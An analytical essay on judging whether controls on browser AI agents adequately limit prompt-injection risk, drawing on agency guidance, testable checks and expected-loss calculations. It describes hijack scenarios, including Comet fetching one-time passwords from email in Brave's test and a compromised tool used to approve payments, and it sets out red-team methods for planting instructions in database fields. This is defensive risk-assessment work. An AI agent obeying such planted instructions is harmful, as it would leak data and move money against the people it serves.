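Governments have been stricter about which tasks to allow. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, advises that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". Forrester's *Five Eyes Cybersecurity Agencies’ Careful Agentic AI Adoption Guidance Operationalized By AEGIS* describes the guidance as aimed at high-impact systems that support governments and critical infrastructure, but the agencies also wrote it for industry, and in August the Australian Signals Directorate (2026)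 gave individuals the same advice about low-risk tasks. An ordinary business therefore can't easily dismiss the guidance as irrelevant.

OWASP (2025), a community that publishes software security guidance, drew on more than 100 specialists to list the ten most critical risks in agentic applications. The first is "agent goal hijack", and indirect prompt injection is an obvious way to cause it. Auth0's *Why Your AI Agents Need an Identity Layer* (2026) also picks out tool misuse and the abuse of identities and privileges, while FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* includes the exploitation of people's trust in agents. TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes OWASP's main principle as "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as it needs for safe, bounded tasks. A company can use the list to look for risks it has missed, but not to determine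 when it has done enough.

NIST has not finished a set of controls for a single agent. It plans one as part of *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*, a project to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI. (A September 2026 executive order told US agencies to call AI "super intelligence".) In October, the project page had only an outline for predictive AI, which makes forecasts and doesn't act on websites.

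*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth et al., 2026), a NIST post, sets out ten principles for managing agents' identities. According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and it should leave records that it can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't yet meet every principle, so a buyer who required all ten might find no product that qualifies.

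In the same month, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for incidents in which agents exceed their instructions. The practices are voluntary and mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, but National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* notes that companies deploying agents can use them too.

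### Requirements that a company can test

A requirement is testable if a company could carry out a check and fail it. This doesn't depend on whether the wording is "shall" or "should". ETSI requires system operators to ensure that AI systems can withstand adversarial attacks, but doesn't specify how many attacks, how skilled the attackers are or how often the system may fail. By contrast, its recommendation that operators be able to restore a "known good state" is easy to test.

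| Requirement | Who asks for it | A check that the company could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has only the permissions it needs | ETSI | Sign in to the agent's account and try an action the task doesn't require |
| The company tests the system before deployment | ETSI | Find a dated test report that matches the settings now in use |
| The company can restore a known good state | ETSI | Corrupt a test record and restore it |
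| The agent can't write to the logs | Australian Signals Directorate | Try to change a log entry from the agent's account |
| The operator decides which actions need approval, not the agent | Australian Signals Directorate | Make a test agent attempt the action without asking, and see whether software stops it |
| The company can quickly stop an agent | NIST, NSA and CISA | Time a drill |

Much of the remaining guidance is general advice. "Least agency" and "low-risk tasks" are sensible guides, but two competent people could apply either to the same agent and disagree about whether it complies. Improving staff's understanding of AI is also sensible, but it doesn't show whether a particular agent is safe enough to use.

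### Six tests of adequacy

The testable requirements, together with the evidence on attacks and oversight, suggest six tests.

**Deterministic controls limit the worst case.** The company writes down the worst thing a completely hijacked agent could do, then identifies the ordinary software that prevents anything worse. The model's refusal doesn't count, because it is a probabilistic control. NIST takes a similar view of agents' identities and permissions. Biometric Update quotes it as saying that "guardrails alone are insufficient".

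The company has to add up the worst case across all its agents. Suppose each of 300 employees has an agent that can edit a different set of 40 customer records. One hijacked agent could corrupt 40 records, but a planted instruction that reached all 300 agents could corrupt 12,000.

**An adaptive attacker has tested the company's own configuration.** Published test results are a poor substitute because they vary with a product's settings and with how far the attacker can adapt. The testers should therefore use the company's site lists, accounts and approval rules, and be able to see why each attempt failed. ETSI recommends independent testers.

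A small test can't support a strong claim. If testers attack 60 scenarios and no attack succeeds, the calculation used for Anthropic's 129 scenarios gives an upper limit on the attack success rate of about 4.9%.

The Australian guidance is more pessimistic. It says that evaluation methods may be sensitive to small changes in wording and only partly reflect real conditions, which can make reliable validation "nearly impossible". Passing a test is therefore not enough reason to approve a dangerous configuration. A failed test still shows that at least one attack works. A company that can't afford a test should assume that every attack succeeds and ask whether it could bear the result.

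Test results also go out of date. ETSI (2026) argues that audits at a single point in time are no longer enough for AI systems that keep changing. ETSI's standard requires reassessing the risks whenever someone introduces or changes a setting. A company should also reassess them when a vendor changes the model or a default.

**The agent can't take an irreversible action alone.** The Australian guidance recommends classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring a person's approval where an error would have serious consequences. The company could instead remove such actions from the agent, which is safer because volunteers in Hossain and colleagues' study approved about a quarter of unsafe requests even on the best approval screen. Approval is enough only if the company could survive one wrong approval.

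NIST also has doubts about frequent approvals. In August, it published *Back to the Future* (Fisher, 2026), a post on identity for agents. According to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, the post compares approval fatigue to the habit of accepting repeated sign-in prompts without reading them, and describes an alternative in which a person approves a "flight plan" in advance and the agent has to stay within it. For a browser agent, a person could approve 20 named records for editing, and software would block edits to any others.

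**Investigators can attribute each action.** For any change made in the past month, they should be able to find out whether an employee or an agent made it, who started the task and what the agent had read. @IT reports that NIST sees shared credentials as a legal and privacy problem as well as a security one, for example in financial transactions and medical information sharing. An agent that works under the employee's login usually fails this test unless the browser keeps its own record of the agent's actions.

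**A named person owns the remaining risk.** Under the Australian guidance, organisations should define legal accountability and risk ownership in their policies. The owner should sign a short statement of the permitted use, the worst case, the yearly loss the company will tolerate and the date of the next review, which makes them answerable for the assumptions. A committee can advise the owner, but if several people share the decision, each may assume that another has checked the payment limit.

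**The company has decided when to suspend use.** It should decide this before an incident, because staff who depend on an agent will have reasons to call an incident minor. Sensible triggers include a confirmed hijack, a public vulnerability without a fix, a logging failure, and an untested change to the model or its defaults. The Australian guidance recommends automatically restricting an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* adds that organisations should confirm they have contained the problem before agents resume work.

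Companies shouldn't copy the American agencies' definition of an incident, however. It covers significant "uninstructed" actions, and National Law Review explains that an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, because an attacker gave the instruction. The distinction makes sense for developers studying agents that misbehave on their own. But a company that used the definition as its only trigger for suspending agents wouldn't have to suspend one that an attacker had hijacked.

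### Calculating the expected loss

The owner needs an estimate of the yearly loss to compare with the company's risk tolerance:

expected yearly loss = tasks × share meeting an attack × success rate × loss per success

Here is an example with its assumptions marked:

| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per year | 1.1 million | Assumption: 1,000 employees, five tasks a day, 220 working days |
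| Share meeting an attack | 1 in 100,000 | Guess, because the published counts of attacks don't yield a rate |
| Success rate | 2% | Borrowed from Claude Opus 5's result on Gray Swan's benchmark, with up to 15 attempts per scenario |
| Loss per success | £10,000 or £2 million | Assumption: a modest fraud or a serious leak |

Eleven tasks a year would meet an attack, and the expected number of successes would be

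1,100,000 × 1/100,000 × 0.02 = 0.22

This is about one successful attack every four and a half years. The expected loss is £2,200 a year if each attack costs the company £10,000, and £440,000 a year if each costs £2 million.

The share of tasks that meet an attack is the least certain input. If it is 1 in 1,000, every result is 100 times as large:

| Share meeting an attack | Successes per year | Expected loss at £10,000 each | Expected loss at £2 million each |
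|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.22 | £2,200 | £440,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 22 | £220,000 | £44 million |

Both shares are plausible. An agent that reads the same three supplier sites every day may rarely encounter an attack, while one that reads a public complaints inbox may encounter many.

A company that doesn't know what share of its tasks attacks will reach can work backwards from the loss it will tolerate. Suppose that is an expected £50,000 a year. If each successful attack costs £10,000, the company can bear five a year, so the agent is acceptable as long as attacks reach no more than one task in 4,400. If each costs £2 million, the limit is one task in 880,000. Few companies could show that they meet the second limit, but a company might find the first plausible after a few months of logs.

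The formula leaves out mistakes that happen without an attacker. If an agent made a £100 mistake once in every 1,000 tasks, the mistakes would cost £110,000 a year, 50 times the £2,200 that attacks would cost in the mildest case. That error rate is invented, but a company can measure its agent's actual error rate much more easily than the rate of rare attacks.

### Why an average can't settle a ruinous loss

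In this example, a company would lose nothing in about 80% of years and at least £2 million in the other 20%, so its loss in any one year would never be £440,000.

Suppose the company has £1.5 million in reserves. The agents save it £600,000 a year, but it pays these savings out to its owners every month, so the reserves don't grow. On average the savings exceed the losses by £160,000 a year, which looks like a reason to go ahead. But if successes are independent, the chance of at least one within five years is

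1 − e^(−0.22 × 5) ≈ 67%

A single £2 million loss exceeds the reserves, so the company would more likely than not go bankrupt within five years. The average includes savings from later years that a bankrupt company would never receive. A company with £500 million in reserves could absorb the same loss, so the same calculation could support different decisions for the two companies.

Successful attacks may also not be independent. If a criminal sends the same planted email to every employee, 22 attacks could succeed in one afternoon instead of being spread over a year. The long-run average would be the same, but the company would have to deal with all 22 at once.

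The owner should therefore first determine the largest loss the company could survive, including a loss caused by many agents at once, and use deterministic controls to keep losses below that limit. Expected loss is useful for comparing the remaining options. Insurance can raise the limit if an insurer will cover this kind of loss, but a payout can't restore the privacy of leaked medical records.

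### Three uses to compare

Suppose a company is considering these three uses:

| Use | What the agent can reach | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Public websites | A separate browser with no logins or imported passwords, and no access to local files or connected services |
| Record updates | One customer database on an allowlist | Its own account, which can edit contact details for 40 customers but can't export, delete or send messages |
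| General assistant | The employee's email, the payment system and the open web | The employee's own permissions, plus approval before the agent sends or pays |

### Research on public sites

A research agent might collect competitors' prices or compare delivery terms. Because it isn't signed in to anything, a hijacker could at worst make it return a false answer, submit a public form or reveal the employee's request.

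This limit holds only while the employee stays signed out. The company should therefore block its internal applications and webmail in the agent's browser if the product allows it. It should also tell employees not to put confidential information in requests, such as the name of a company it secretly plans to buy.

The company may not need precise attack rates for a small trial. Suppose its agents carry out 20,000 research tasks a year, one in 1,000 meets an attack, and each successful attack costs £500. Even if every attack succeeds, the expected loss is £10,000 a year. At 1.1 million tasks a year, the same assumptions give an expected loss of £550,000, so the company would need test results before expanding from a trial to general use.

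The other tests are fairly easy to pass. The agent changes no company records, so the browser's history may be enough to attribute its actions. The main irreversible actions are submitting forms and relying on a false answer. The company can prevent form submissions by blocking them, where the product allows this, or by having an employee watch the agent when a site contains a form. An employee should also open the original page before spending money based on the agent's answer. The head of the research team could own the risk, and should suspend use if an update starts importing logins or turns on access to other services.

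With these conditions, the restrictions are adequate for most companies. The use also stays within the Australian guidance's limit of low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and resembles what Gartner would allow in a pilot.

### Record updates on internal sites

The second agent enters new telephone numbers and addresses. An employee reads the customer's message and types only the new details into the request, so the agent never opens the inbox. The worst a hijacker could do through one account is falsify contact details for 40 customers or misreport what the agent has done.

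With 300 such agents, the total could still be 12,000 records. The company can reduce this by having the database limit each agent account to ten edits a day. Even an attacker who hijacked every agent could then change no more than 3,000 records before the next day's check. Most companies could repair that damage if they keep old versions of the records and hold new delivery addresses until someone has checked them.

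Adaptive testing is still necessary with the allowlist, because an internal database may contain text that outsiders wrote. Testers should plant instructions in every field that a customer or supplier can fill in, including notes from web forms, and revise the instructions after each failed attempt. They should also try to make the agent edit the record of a customer outside its assigned 40. If the database permits even one such edit, a deterministic control is faulty, and the company should fix it before going further.

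If each false record costs £1,000 to find and correct, the example's 0.22 successes a year would cost £220. If attacks reached one task in 1,000, there would be 22 successes, costing £22,000. A company doing 1.1 million updates could probably accept either cost, so its decision doesn't depend much on the attack rate, the input it knows least about. Both costs assume one false record per success, and would be ten times as high if each success used all ten of an account's daily edits to create false records.

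Because the agent has its own account, the database's log separates the agent's edits from the employee's. The head of customer operations would be a sensible owner, since that person benefits from faster updates and has to deal with misdirected parcels. One attempted export should be enough to suspend an account.

These restrictions are adequate provided the company has tested them and not only written them down. They would stop being adequate if someone let the agent use the employee's own account to save time. The site list would be unchanged, but a hijacker could then do whatever the employee could do in the database.

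### Email, payments and the open web

An agent that reads invoices, looks up suppliers and pays bills would save more time than either of the other two. The Australian guidance describes a similar procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. In this invented case, an attacker takes over a low-risk tool connected to the agent and uses the agent's privileges to change contracts and approve payments. The audit logs look legitimate because a trusted agent carried out each action.

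A company could limit part of the harm by having its bank refuse payments over £500, or to anyone not on a list of approved suppliers. Either rule would hold even if the agent obeyed an attacker completely.

Email is harder to limit. A mailbox may contain contracts, personal data and links for resetting passwords, so a hijacker could use it to reach accounts that the company never meant to give the agent. In Brave's test, Comet fetched one-time passwords from a user's email. The company therefore can't work out the worst case just by listing the sites where it has signed the agent in.

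Approval helps, but it doesn't set a firm limit. Suppose the agent always asks before it sends or pays, and employees approve 24.2% of unsafe requests, the rate for the best screen in Hossain and colleagues' study. Expected successful attacks then fall from 0.22 to about 0.053 a year. At £2 million per successful attack, the expected annual loss falls from £440,000 to about £106,000. If attacks reach one task in 1,000, about five still succeed each year, and the expected annual loss is about £10.6 million.

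Even one in 1,000 may be too weak a standard for a targeted company, because the attacker can send its accounts department any number of planted invoices.

This use fails the first test because software doesn't limit the harm that can come through email. It also fails the test for irreversible actions if one wrong approval could be ruinous. A good log would make the agent's actions attributable but wouldn't recover a leaked contract. A manager could sign a statement accepting the risk but couldn't honestly say how large it was. The restrictions are therefore inadequate, and a lower published attack success rate alone wouldn't make them adequate.

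The company could still automate parts of the work. A logged-out agent could look up suppliers, and another could read invoices and draft payments without being able to make them. An employee would then check the account number against the supplier's existing record and pay the bill. Each part would need its own assessment, and the company would have to stop the first agent from passing planted instructions to the second.

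### Where analysts would still differ

Analysts who accept all six tests could still disagree about customer records, because "low-risk" in the Australian guidance could describe a task either before or after controls are applied. Customers' addresses are personal data, so a company that judged the task before controls might call it sensitive and rule it out. A company that judged it after controls could point out that a hijacker can alter only a few records and can't export any. The second reading fits better with the guidance's advice on access and reversibility, which would have little purpose if companies could never apply it to important tasks. But the agencies put "non-sensitive" next to "low-risk", which favours the stricter reading for data such as medical records.

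Analysts also differ on how far to rely on monitoring. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, Steve Wilson, chief AI officer of the security company Exabeam, compares agents with people inside an organisation, who can also be confused or manipulated. He expects effective security to come from discipline, monitoring and containment. On that view, a company might let an agent use email as employees do, and watch for unusual behaviour. The comparison is reasonable for mistakes the company can reverse, but an alarm would come too late for a leaked customer list, so David C's preference for deterministic limits is more persuasive in that case.

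A sole trader might accept the general assistant. If the business account never holds more than £300 and the mailbox contains little except newsletters and receipts, the worst case may be small enough without elaborate controls. The trader still needs to check which accounts someone could take over by resetting a password through that mailbox.

Even with adequate restrictions, the company still has to decide whether to use an agent at all. The Australian guidance suggests considering other solutions for repetitive tasks, including dropping processes of little value. For address changes, the company could let customers sign in and update their own details through a form. An analyst might agree that the record-updating agent is safe enough and still recommend the form, because it has no model for an attacker to hijack.
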